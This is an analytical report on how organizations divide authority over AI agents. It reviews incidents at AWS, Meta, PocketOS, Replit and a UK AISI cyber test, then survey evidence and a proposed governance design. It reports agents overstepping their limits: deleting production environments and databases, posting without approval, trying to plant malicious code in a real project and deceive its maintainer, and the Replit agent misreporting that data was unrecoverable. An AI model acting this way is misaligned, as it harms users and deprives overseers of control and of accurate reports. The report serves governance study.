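Policies and surveys describe how organizations mean to divide decisions about AI, but incidents can show who actually made them. Each case below raises the same questions: who gave the agent its permissions, who reviewed the use beforehand, who noticed the failure, who stopped it, and who had more or less authority afterwards. Published accounts rarely name the person who set a permission. They give more detail about new safeguards, which organizations have good reason to announce.

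The decisions can fail in three ways. In a failure of permission, the agent could do more than its task required. In a failure of review, nobody with the power to refuse the use or action examined it, or somebody examined it and missed the problem. In a failure of stopping, the harm continued because nobody noticed it or nobody could stop it in time. One incident can involve all three.

### Amazon's cloud outage in December 2025

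In mid-December 2025, a service that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, use to track their spending went down for 13 hours. The Financial Times article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026) traces the outage to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, citing four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make some changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

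Amazon told Rosner-Uddin that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". Employees said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them. Kiro therefore inherited too much access from the engineer, as the retailer's refund agent did from the supervisor's account. It isn't public who set the engineer's permissions or how long they had been too broad.

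Two checks could have prevented the deletion. By default, Kiro asks for authorization before it acts, and The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) reports that the agent's changes normally need sign-off from two people. According to Rosner-Uddin, the engineers did not need a second person's approval this time. The accounts don't establish whether the engineer approved the deletion or had turned the prompts off. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", so quite possibly nobody was reading prompts.

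It is also unclear who noticed the outage. Amazon says that it affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer inquired about it, so staff or automatic monitoring probably found it.

According to the Financial Times, Kiro chose to delete the environment as a way to solve a problem. The broad access made the outage possible, but on this account the agent's choice caused it. Amazon blames "user error" and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A person with the same access could have deleted the environment too, but an ordinary tool deletes what an engineer tells it to delete, while Kiro reportedly selected the deletion itself.

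Both sides have reasons to prefer their own explanation. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies. The Financial Times relied on anonymous employees, and some of the employees it spoke to doubted that AI tools were useful for most of their work.

The choice of explanation also affects who loses authority. If a badly configured account was the cause, the people who manage engineers' access have to fix it, but if the agent was the cause, somebody has to decide whether Kiro may change live systems at all. Amazon acted on the first explanation by training its staff and requiring peer review for access to *production*, the live systems that customers use. An engineer who could previously act alone now needs a colleague's review, which gives the colleague something close to a veto. Amazon has not announced any new limit on Kiro.

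Employees also told Rosner-Uddin about an earlier disruption involving another of Amazon's AI tools, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", and later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The two statements can both be true if the disruption affected only an internal system.

### The target for using AI tools

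Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked adoption closely, Rosner-Uddin reports. Huang describes the target as requiring each engineer to use the company's tool for at least 80% of their weekly work, which would be much more demanding. A month before the outage, Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) described an internal memo that steered engineers toward Kiro. Amazon would keep supporting the tools already in use but did not plan to add more from other companies.

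Executives who set such a target do not approve individual changes, but they influence how often engineers hand tasks to an agent. There is no public evidence that the target led anyone to use Kiro on the day of the outage. But the target does give management a conflict of interest, because the people who want usage to rise also have to judge when it has become too risky.

The pressure seems to have continued. In May, Fortune (2026) reported complaints from Amazon employees, one of whom described "so much pressure" to use the tools. Amazon had evidently told staff that heavy use would not count in their performance reviews, but several worried that managers were watching their use anyway. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by how much AI they used. Pressure can therefore start with a colleague who has no authority over AI policy.

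### Amazon's shopping site in March 2026

In early March 2026, four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website within a week. In one, customers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for a meeting about the site's recent problems. The note described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors.

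Somebody then removed the reference to AI before the meeting, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), which cites the Financial Times as having seen both versions. This might have been an honest correction or an attempt to avoid embarrassment. Either way, whoever edits such a document has considerable influence, because the people at the meeting will try to fix the causes it lists.

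In its public reply, Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The tool changed nothing itself, so narrower permissions would not have helped. Only the engineer reviewed the advice. Someone was presumably responsible for the wiki, but may not have known that an AI tool was giving engineers its old pages as current advice.

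Accounts differ on whether Amazon then took authority away from anyone. The Financial Times reports that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president who called the meeting, wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Both could be accurate if the note restated an existing rule, or proposed one that Amazon never adopted. Roytburg, citing CNBC, writes that Treadwell also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site.

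A sign-off rule would take up senior engineers' time. Engineers had told the Financial Times that job cuts left their units with more urgent incidents each day, though Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages. A senior engineer who has to approve dozens of AI-assisted changes between emergencies could easily become as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts.

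### Advice that exposed data at Meta

Bad advice also caused the incident at Meta in March 2026. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyze it. The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, writes that the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval.

The answer was wrong, and an employee, apparently the one who had asked the question, acted on it. This gave engineers access to large amounts of company and user data that they were not authorized to see. The exposure lasted almost two hours according to Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, and over two according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

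The incident depended on two permissions. The agent could post to the forum without confirmation, and an employee could change who had access to sensitive data. The damage came from the employee's permission, which may have existed long before the agent did. Someone concerned only with AI would look at the agent's permission instead.

The Information reported that an agent caused the exposure by acting without approval. A Meta spokesperson replied that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", that a disclaimer identified it as a bot, and that the engineer who followed the advice could have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing "other checks". Both accounts are incomplete. Posting the answer was itself an action that the agent's user had not approved, so it was an alignment-relevant failure, though a minor one until somebody relied on the answer.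 And if "other checks" were optional, blaming the engineer overlooks Meta's earlier decision to let one employee open sensitive data to colleagues based only on a forum post.

Nobody has said publicly who noticed the exposure or who ended it. Meta said "no user data was mishandled". ITPro reports that a security review followed, but its results are not public, so we don't know whether Meta revised what the agent may post or what the employee may change.

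### One person with every role: PocketOS and Replit

PocketOS is a small company whose software helps rental businesses manage bookings. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database and all the backups in nine seconds. The agent used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 through Cursor, a coding tool from another company. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent had misinterpreted a routine task. The outage lasted 30 hours, and customers lost reservations and records. An AI wrote the OECD's short summary, which doesn't identify who had given the agent its access.

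In a small firm without separate reviewers, the person who connects an agent is often the one who would assess its risks, approve its use and monitor it. Responsibility is clear, but nobody else can ask why the agent needs permission to delete anything.

No stop procedure could have saved the database. Even OpenAI's 35-second stop mechanism would have been too slow. The decisions that mattered came earlier, when somebody let the agent delete production data and somebody arranged the backups so that the same agent could reach them. Whoever arranged the backups may have wanted only to protect against a broken disk, without thinking about AI.

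Suppliers also make some of these choices for a small firm. A coding tool's default settings can determine whether a destructive command needs confirmation, and a hosting company's defaults can determine whether deleting a database also deletes its backups. A firm is more likely to accept these defaults if it has no security department to check them.

In 2025, an investor was using Replit's AI coding agent to build a prototype on top of a database of business contacts. According to Huang, the investor wrote the most important limits in capital letters, and the agent performed well enough for eight days. On the ninth day, it deleted 1,206 records of executives and created about 4,000 fake user records.

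Here, too, one person was the user, the reviewer and the only one able to object. But the investor was paying attention and had set explicit limits, though only as instructions.

The agent also wrongly told the investor that the data could not be recovered. Someone who believed this might have given up on the records. An organization repairing damage from an agent therefore needs a source of information other than the agent, such as a log or a colleague who knows the database, and a person working alone may have neither.

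### A government test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, using agents built on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 actions that targeted real people or organizations outside the test. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and deceive its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

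#### Who approved internet access with the safeguards off?

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI's researchers gave the models internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. AISI made both choices deliberately, because the agents needed to download tools and testing filtered models would not show what an attacker could get out of them.

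The incident report uses "we" for these decisions and names no person or function. AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for previous generations of models, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It seems that nobody had the task of reassessing the risk when a stronger model arrived.

The developers also had a part in this. They let AISI disable the filters only because it was a trusted testing partner, and AISI opened the connection. Either choice is fairly safe by itself. A model without filters can do little harm in a sealed environment, and customers use filtered models on the open internet every day. It isn't public whether anyone at Anthropic or OpenAI had considered the combination.

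#### Who noticed, and who stopped it?

On the morning of July 28, monitoring alerted AISI's security team to data leaving a test system through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The people running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

That was a quick stop, but the behavior had begun on July 25. The security team was using general monitoring, and nobody, including Anthropic, was watching the test itself as it ran. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's recent work on monitoring had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties, and that it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Each organization monitored its own systems, and nobody was responsible for a failure in a test that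 involved both until the traffic looked strange.

The maintainer also limited the damage, as did a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it only in an isolated environment. Neither had any part in the test. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

#### How much did the setup explain?

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks talk of AI "going rogue" risks hiding the human decisions behind the incident. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American for its article *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI partly agrees. Nobody had told the agents to stay off the internet or to leave real people alone, and in some runs a mistake in the task made it look impossible to solve within its limits. But agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the information they needed.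 AISI did not intend the agents to attack strangers, so this was an alignment-relevant failure even though the test's design made it more likely.

#### Who gained or lost authority?

AISI's researchers now have to justify internet access, which they could previously leave on by default. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test, and extra checks that each task can be solved as intended.

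Anthropic gained some authority over outside testers. It paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and then asked every organization that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to certain practices. These practices require tests to run without internet access by default, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. Prompts must state what is off limits, and a monitor must end any run that crosses those limits. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic works with the testers to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

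These conditions are sensible, but they give a developer more influence over the people who check its models. AISI is useful partly because it can run tests that Anthropic might not choose. Anthropic should therefore have a say in how testers contain a model, but not in what they test for.

Anthropic had reported three other incidents on July 30, in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests. A third party had left the internet connection open by mistake, and the models had been told they had no connection. AISI's staff could at least have reconsidered a decision they knew they had made, whereas only a check of the actual connection would have revealed the problem in these three incidents.

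### Permission, review and stopping

The Kiro, PocketOS, Replit and AISI cases were all failures of permission. Narrower access could have prevented the damage in each case, and the people who control access would not have needed to predict what the agent would do. For instance, an administrator can keep backups out of an agent's reach without knowing why the agent might delete them. Restricting the agent would have helped much less in the two cases of bad advice, because employees made the harmful changes with their own access. A company that responds to every incident by restricting its agents would not fix that problem.

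The failures of review differ more. AWS normally had a second approver but did not require one. AISI's judgment was out of date. At Meta and on Amazon's shopping site, the only person checking the advice was the one who wanted an answer. The experiment with professional analysts suggests that this check is weak even when the person is an expert.

The authority to stop a system helped only where the harm took time. AISI could end a test that had been running for days, and someone at Meta could close access that had been open for two hours. At PocketOS, the harm was done before anyone could react. For actions that are fast and hard to undo, an organization has to rely on permissions and review.

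None of these accounts mentions a legal, privacy or compliance department, or an AI governance committee, reviewing the use beforehand. Reporters may not have asked, and a committee may well have approved the tools in general terms. Still, surveys often name these groups as responsible for AI governance, and they are absent from the accounts of what happened after the incidents too. The publicly known powers granted after the incidents went mostly to other engineers, to the people who run tests and, in AISI's case, to the model's developer.

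### Why published incidents are a biased sample

Published incidents are mostly cases in which the checks failed, because organizations seldom report failures that they catch early. They therefore can't show how often the same checks work. If an AWS engineer had read Kiro's plan and refused it, there would have been no outage for an article to report.

Whether a failure becomes public also depends on who discloses it. Employees told reporters about the Amazon case, and The Information saw Meta's internal documents. AISI chose to publish its own report, so its case is by far the best documented. That could make its arrangements look worse than those of an organization that kept quiet.

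Dramatic failures are more likely to become public. Losing a database halts a business at once, but an agent that falsely closes complaints can continue for months while its managers are pleased with it. All the cases here also come from software work or cybersecurity testing. Broad permissions may therefore look like the main problem partly because they cause damage that is easy to see and describe.

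Reports of failures also usually omit how often nothing went wrong. Amazon has not published how often Kiro worked on live systems with broad access without doing harm. AISI does give the number of runs, and agents overstepped in 9 of the 43 with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). Even these rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because AISI had removed the safeguards. Some runs also affected later ones, because agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind.

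An organization may not know about all of its own failures. After the incident, AISI searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behavior it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Few companies keep such complete records of what their agents did, and even fewer would have a reason to reread them.

### The cases compared

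In the table, "not public" means that the accounts by the organizations and news outlets named above don't include the information. A dash marks questions about PocketOS and Replit that the OECD's summary and Huang's essay are too short to cover.

| Case | Who granted the permissions? | Who reviewed beforehand? | Who noticed, and who stopped it? | Who gained or lost authority? | Type of failure |
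|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, December 2025 | Kiro inherited an engineer's access, and who set that access is not public | No second approver | Not public | Engineers need peer review for production access | Permission and review (Amazon blames user error, employees point to the AI tool) |
| Amazon's shopping site, March 2026 (the incident involving AI advice) | The engineer used their own access | The engineer who followed the advice | Not public | Disputed: senior sign-off according to the Financial Times, no new approvals according to Amazon | Review |
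| Meta, March 2026 | Not public, for either the agent's posting or the employee's access | The agent's user did not approve the post, and the employee relied on it | Not public, exposure lasted about two hours | Not public, a security review followed | Review, and permission to post and to open data (Meta blames the engineer) |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | – | Probably nobody separate from the user | Nobody could have stopped it in nine seconds | – | Permission and review |
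| Replit, 2025 | The investor, within Replit's settings | The investor | The investor noticed | – | Permission, with limits only in the instructions |
| AISI, July 2026 | AISI opened the internet connection and turned off filters, as the developers allowed | AISI, but for earlier models | AISI's security team noticed, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert | AISI's researchers must justify internet access, and Anthropic sets conditions for outside testers | Permission, outdated review and late detection |

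## Does any arrangement catch more failures?

Nobody seems to have measured directly whether one way of dividing authority over AI catches more failures than another. Some surveys link clear ownership to better results, but they measure results by maturity scores and managers' confidence. Hospitals and banks have reviewed statistical models for much longer than anyone has reviewed AI agents, and their experience supports independent testing more than putting any particular function in charge.

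### Clear ownership and higher scores

McKinsey scores how mature an organization's management of AI is, from 1 (basic practices exist) to 4 (a comprehensive program is fully running). Organizations that put AI-specific roles or internal audit and ethics teams in charge average 2.6, while those with no clearly accountable function average 1.8. McKinsey takes this as support for explicitly assigning ownership and decision rights.

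The 2.6 is the average for only the best-scoring kinds of owner. All organizations average 2.3, and since only about 5% have no responsible function, those with any kind of owner must also average about 2.3. Having some owner goes with a difference of about half a point, and the other 0.3 or so of the 0.8-point gap depends on who the owner is. Only about 25 organizations have no owner, but a gap that large on such a short scale is unlikely to be chance.

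A bigger problem is that the score partly measures governance itself. It covers five areas: strategy, risk management, data and technology, governance, and the governance of agents. An organization with nobody in charge will almost automatically score badly on governance, and probably on the governance of agents too. If the five areas count equally, an organization that scores two levels lower than another in those two areas and the same in the other three will be 0.8 lower overall. That is an extreme case, but it would produce the whole gap even if both organizations caught the same number of failures.

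Respondents also rate their own organizations, and a manager who runs an AI governance team has reasons to rate that team's work highly. BizTechReports' *Many Large Organizations Are Overestimating Their Responsible AI Maturity* describes a 2021 BCG survey in which 55% of respondents overestimated how mature their program was.

Spending could also explain some of the gap. Organizations that spend at least $25 million on managing AI responsibly score significantly higher, according to McKinsey. Stanford HAI reports that 41% of companies with at least $30 billion in revenue expected to spend that much, while most companies with under $1 billion expected to spend less than $5 million. A very large company can afford both a head of AI governance and a team of testers. If the testers find the failures, anyone relying on a survey that covers only who is in charge will credit the head of AI governance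 instead.

The average score rose from 2.0 to 2.3 between the two surveys, while the share of organizations with no responsible function fell. This doesn't show that ownership helped, because McKinsey sent the earlier survey to a different group of respondents and scored four areas instead of five.

### Why a low incident count can mislead

About 8% of organizations reported an incident in both surveys, even though more of them had named an owner by the second. If clearer ownership prevented failures, that share should have fallen. The share calling their response to incidents "excellent" also fell from 28% to 18%, and "good" from 39% to 24%.

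Only organizations that had experienced an incident rated their response, roughly 60 in the first survey and 40 in the second. With groups this small, the fall in "excellent" ratings could easily be due to chance. The fall in the combined share of "excellent" and "good" ratings, from 67% to 42%, probably isn't. But it could mean that organizations handled incidents worse, that incidents became harder to handle, or that managers now expect more of themselves.

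The 8% is even harder to interpret, because an organization can report only the failures it finds. Suppose one retailer's agent fails 20 times in a year and the staff notice 2 of them. A second retailer's agent fails 5 times and the staff notice 4. The second retailer has the better agent and much better detection, but it reports twice as many incidents.

Another Stanford HAI figure has the same ambiguity. Among organizations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. Their agents may have failed more often, or their staff may have become better at noticing failures.

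A quarter of respondents also said that their policies on responsible AI had reduced incidents. This is surprising because only about 8% of organizations reported an incident in either survey. Some respondents may have counted smaller problems as incidents. Most of the others were presumably estimating how many incidents they would have had without the policies, which they could not count.

An outsider can measure how many failures an organization detects by finding the failures first and then checking which ones the organization knew about. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), did this for medical harm unrelated to AI. The inspector general's office had already identified 299 harm events among 770 patients discharged in October 2018, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm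 events* (2025). The office then asked the hospitals about 266 of these events, and 49% were missing from their reporting and surveillance systems.

Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that in 46% of the missed events, staff had not considered what happened to be harm. A better reporting form would not help much with these events. Similarly, employees at the retailer will not report a false closure if they think of it as a complaint that took two messages to settle.

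Detection had improved since 2012, when hospitals missed 86% of harm events, according to TechTarget. A hospital that goes from recording 14% of its harm events to recording half will report more than three times as many, even if its care is no worse. Managers who reward low incident counts would penalize this hospital for detecting more of its harm events.

### Confidence in complying with the AI Act

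The IAPP's spring 2024 survey directly compares the functions that lead AI governance, but it measures confidence rather than failures caught. Overall, 52% of respondents were somewhat or totally confident that their organization could comply with the EU's AI Act. The share was 74% where ethics and compliance had primary responsibility for AI governance, 67% where privacy did, and 36% where IT did. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* concludes that privacy teams and ethics and compliance teams are probably the better choices to lead AI governance, and that IT and audit are poor ones.

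The low figure for IT may reflect lower AI use more than lower competence. Organizations with IT in charge were less likely to use AI, and 46% of respondents at organizations that did not use AI answered that the Act did not apply to them. Each such answer lowers the share of confident respondents, even if nobody doubts the organization could comply.

Organizations with ethics and compliance in charge were also larger, which complicates the comparison. They averaged 43,460 employees, compared with 24,565 for the whole sample. There were only about 40 of them, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 88%.

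The case against audit is weaker still. Among respondents who worked in audit, 38% were not at all confident, compared with 14% overall. But auditors look for gaps in other people's work, so they may have known more about what was missing. High confidence is also ambiguous, since people could feel confident either because a function does excellent work or because it fails to look for problems.

People answered before the Act was in force, so no real inspection had tested their confidence. Even if their confidence was justified, it concerned only the Act's duties, which don't require anyone to look for the refund agent's false closures.

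### Who tests AI in hospitals?

US hospitals have for decades used *predictive AI*, software that estimates, for example, which patients are likely to get worse or need another stay. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a national survey in which hospitals reported who was accountable for evaluating these models and how many they had tested on data from their own hospital or group. Asking about tests is more useful than asking about confidence, because a hospital either ran a test or did not.

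Of the hospitals that used predictive AI models in 2024, 66% named a predictive AI committee as accountable, 60% named department heads, 55% a designated senior executive and 41% IT staff. Hospitals could name several, and 74% did. Chang and colleagues compare this to the three lines in banking. The comparison is generous, because the three lines have different tasks, while four accountable groups in a hospital may run separate checks or may each assume that another has run the test.

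Testing varied a great deal between hospitals:

| Hospitals | Tested most or all models for accuracy | Evaluated or monitored most or all models after launch |
|---|---|---|
| All that use predictive AI | 71% | 58% |
| Independent | 41% | 38% |
| Part of a group | 76% | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 65% |

Belonging to a group made a much larger difference than size did. A group can employ specialists whom a single hospital could not afford. This advantage may be smaller than it appears, though, because the question's wording allowed a group to count one test of a model on its combined data for every member. At another 15% of hospitals, the respondent, typically the chief information officer, did not know how many models anyone had tested for accuracy.

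Chang and colleagues do not report whether hospitals with a committee tested more than hospitals where IT or a single executive was accountable. The same survey covers both accountability and testing, and the American Hospital Association sells the data, so a researcher could check. Hospitals with committees tend to have more money, so the analysis would have to compare hospitals of similar size and wealth. Even then, it would not show whether the hospitals that test more also catch more failures.

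There is good evidence that testing matters. Epic, a leading supplier of hospital records software, sold a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that an outside test gave the model a score of 0.63, far below the advertised performance. This means that if one patient develops sepsis and another does not, the model gives the first patient the higher risk 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. A hospital that relied on the supplier's figures would not have known how poorly the model performed, whichever department was in charge.

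Some hospitals make such a test part of the approval. At UW Health in Wisconsin, a committee oversees AI that affects clinical care. Its principles require a check of each model's performance on the hospital's own live data and a review by clinicians, and call for measuring practical effects, such as how many alarms the model sets off. According to *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, the committee does not oversee models without a clear connection to care, such as one that predicts whether a bill will be paid. Billing was the fastest-growing use of predictive AI in Chang and colleagues' data, rising from 36% to 61% of hospitals that use predictive AI in a year. If nobody else tests the billing models at a hospital with similar rules, nobody may be responsible for their failures.

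Most published advice on hospital committees isn't based on counts of failures. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, for example, collects recommendations that appear in at least two earlier articles, including one for a committee of data scientists, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and patients. Expert agreement is a reasonable starting point, but it doesn't show that such a committee finds more failures than one competent tester would.

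### Independent review in banks

Banks have employed separate teams to check their models for many years, but even formally independent reviewers can yield to pressure. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades in credit derivatives. Earlier that year, the bank's independent model review group had approved a new model that roughly halved the estimate of how much the trading unit could lose in a day. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying and pasting, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The bank's own investigation found evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of pressure from the unit, and that this may have made them more willing to overlook flaws.

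One disaster doesn't show how well such reviews usually work. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) offers broader evidence by comparing different banks' risk estimates for the same borrower, which is possible because large loans often come from several banks together. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates, which reduce the capital a bank must hold. The bias existed even though supervisors expected these banks to validate their models independently. It might have been worse without validation, but the study couldn't test this because it had no comparable group of banks without reviewers.

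### What carries over to AI agents

The clearest lesson from hospitals is that an organization should test a bought system on its own cases. Before launch, the retailer could run the refund agent on several hundred old complaints and compare its decisions with the outcomes the retailer already knows to be correct. The retailer should repeat the test whenever the model or the instructions change. Hospitals are weaker at repeat testing, since more of them test most of their models for accuracy than keep checking after launch.

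Banks' experience suggests protecting whoever runs the test. A tester who reports to the head of customer service and whose bonus depends on launching before the holiday season is in much the same position as JPMorgan's reviewers.

Other parts of this experience apply less well to agents. A sepsis model produces one number per patient, and the hospital learns within days whether the patient had sepsis, whereas a refund agent takes many steps and the retailer may never learn of a false closure. The hospital survey also covers accuracy and bias, which are defined in advance, but an agent can fail in ways nobody thought to define.

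Hospitals are moving beyond the AI systems they know how to test. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the rate a year earlier. The most common use was software that writes clinical notes from recorded conversations with patients. A note can leave out a symptom or add one the patient never mentioned, and someone has to compare it with the conversation to catch the error. The testing figures above do not cover these systems.

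### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could plant known failures in agents' work and count how many each arrangement catches. Companies already test their staff in a similar way with fake phishing emails. In an experiment with paid testers, Anthropic planted a dangerous command in a permission prompt, but the experiment compared people with an automatic check, not different ways of organizing a company.

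The main difficulty is to separate ownership from testing, since organizations that have one often have the other. Researchers could recruit customer service teams that use similar agents and assign them at random to four groups:

| | No independent tester | Independent tester |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing division of responsibility** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Named owner who can change or stop the agent** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

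All four groups would get the same number of extra staff hours. Otherwise, a better result in group 4 might only show that staff find more failures when they work more hours. Group 1, for example, would spend its extra hours on its usual reviews.

The researchers would place orders under invented names, to avoid harming real customers, and then alter the agent's records. Some records would show a complaint marked closed without being resolved. Others would include a refund split to avoid review, or a note about a check that never happened. The researchers should also plant a few security and privacy faults, which existing departments ought to catch. If the teams find most of those faults but few of the false closures, the problem is what reviewers look for, since general inattention would affect both. Unaltered cases would show how often each group raises a false alarm.

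The researchers would record whether anyone found each failure, how long it took, and whether anyone corrected the cause as well as the individual case. A named owner might help most with correcting causes, since a tester may have no power to change the agent.

The study would be large but feasible. Suppose teams without a tester catch 30% of the planted failures, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 50%. If each team faces five failures and some teams are moderately better than others at catching them, the researchers would need about 34 teams with a tester and 34 without. They could use the same teams to compare ownership, so about 70 would be enough for both questions. Testing whether an owner and a tester work especially well together would require more teams.

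Researchers can plant only the failures they think of, and staff who know about the study may search harder than usual. The researchers should therefore add a second part, modeled on the inspector general's work, in which outsiders read a random sample of real cases, list the failures and check which ones the company already knew about.

The outsiders will miss some failures too, but two of them working separately can estimate how many. Suppose the first finds 30 failures and the second finds 20, with 10 on both lists. The second found a third of the failures on the first list. If the second finds a third of all failures, those 20 are a third of the total, which is about 60. Together the two found 40 different failures, so about 20 remain undiscovered. This estimate will be too low if some failures are hard for everybody to see, as flattery may be.

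It would be cheaper to study changes that organizations are making anyway. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that the certification's standards cover governance and the monitoring and validation of safety performance. Researchers could compare how many failures hospitals detect before and after certification. Hospitals that volunteer early are probably more careful to begin with, so the fairest comparison group would be hospitals that apply a year or two later.

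A single company can also learn from a small version of the experiment. If the retailer plants ten false closures and nobody finds any of them within a month, its true detection rate for such failures is very probably below 26%. The retailer would then know that its present arrangement does not work, though not which arrangement works best.

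## How can the decisions be divided so that each has an owner?

The online retailer has to assign the eight decisions now, long before any study shows which arrangement catches the most failures. In the allocation below, the head of customer service owns the refund agent and answers for whatever it does, including things nobody intended. The retailer also creates one new post, for a tester who looks for unintended behavior. The tester reports to the head of risk management, and the tester's pay does not depend on how fast the agent closes complaints.

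### The eight decisions at the retailer

| Decision | Who decides | Who can veto | Evidence required | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Chief executive | Board | A comparison with current staff and with a fixed workflow, including the cost of checking the agent | A yearly review, or losses above a set sum |
| Model | Head of engineering | Tester, plus security and legal for the contract | Published tests of cheating and of resistance to attack, and a run on 300 old complaints | Any new version, even one the supplier calls minor |
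| Uses | Head of customer service | Legal and compliance | A list of allowed and forbidden tasks, with the likely cost of an error in each | A new kind of request, product or law |
| Data and tools | Head of engineering | Privacy and security | A demonstration that forbidden actions fail from the agent's own account | Any new connection or change to the account |
| Instructions | Product manager | Tester and legal | The same 300 complaints, run before and after the change | Any rewording, or a new target for the agent |
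| Going live | Head of customer service | Tester | A pilot in which the tester checks every closed complaint against the payments, and a successful stop drill | Each increase in the share of customers |
| Approval of single actions | Head of customer service | Finance | The approvers' results on planted bad requests | A missed plant, or a cluster of refunds just below the limit |
| Change or stop | Product manager for changes, anyone on duty for a stop, head of customer service for a restart | Tester, for changes and restarts | A new run for a change, reasonable suspicion for a stop, a corrected cause for a restart | Every stop, and every failed drill |

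The $100 limit now applies to the total the agent pays on one complaint, and the refund tool enforces it. After one $90 refund, a second would bring the total to $180, so the tool would hold it until an employee approved it. The agent also gets its own account instead of a supervisor's. IMDA advises that users should not be able to give an agent greater permissions than their own. Using the supervisor's login would follow that advice but still let the agent refund $2,000, so the retailer also has to limit the agent's account to what the task requires.

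Suppose the product manager wants to add "close complaints promptly" to the instructions. The agent first handles the 300 old complaints under both versions, and the tester reads the cases where its decision differs from the known correct outcome. If the agent wrongly closes 2 complaints under the old wording and 15 under the new one, the tester refuses the change. The product manager can try another wording the same afternoon. A rerun cannot show how customers would have replied, so the retailer still needs a pilot before going live.

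Employees who approve large refunds see a few lines with the complaint, the total paid so far and the delivery record, taken from the retailer's systems rather than the agent's summary. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the May update recommends monitoring how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond. These figures are easy to collect but ambiguous, because a low override rate may only mean that the agent is good. Planting bad requests is a better way to check whether approvers are reading what they are sent.

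The chief executive may overrule the tester, but only in writing and with reasons, and the board sees every such case. The chief executive may not overrule legal or privacy on what the law permits. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar record for AI developers. Someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the outcome has to challenge the decision before it is made, and the record names whoever overrode a warning. If something goes wrong, reviewers judge whether the decision-maker answered the warning properly. A chief executive who gave good reasons could therefore defend a decision that turned out badly.

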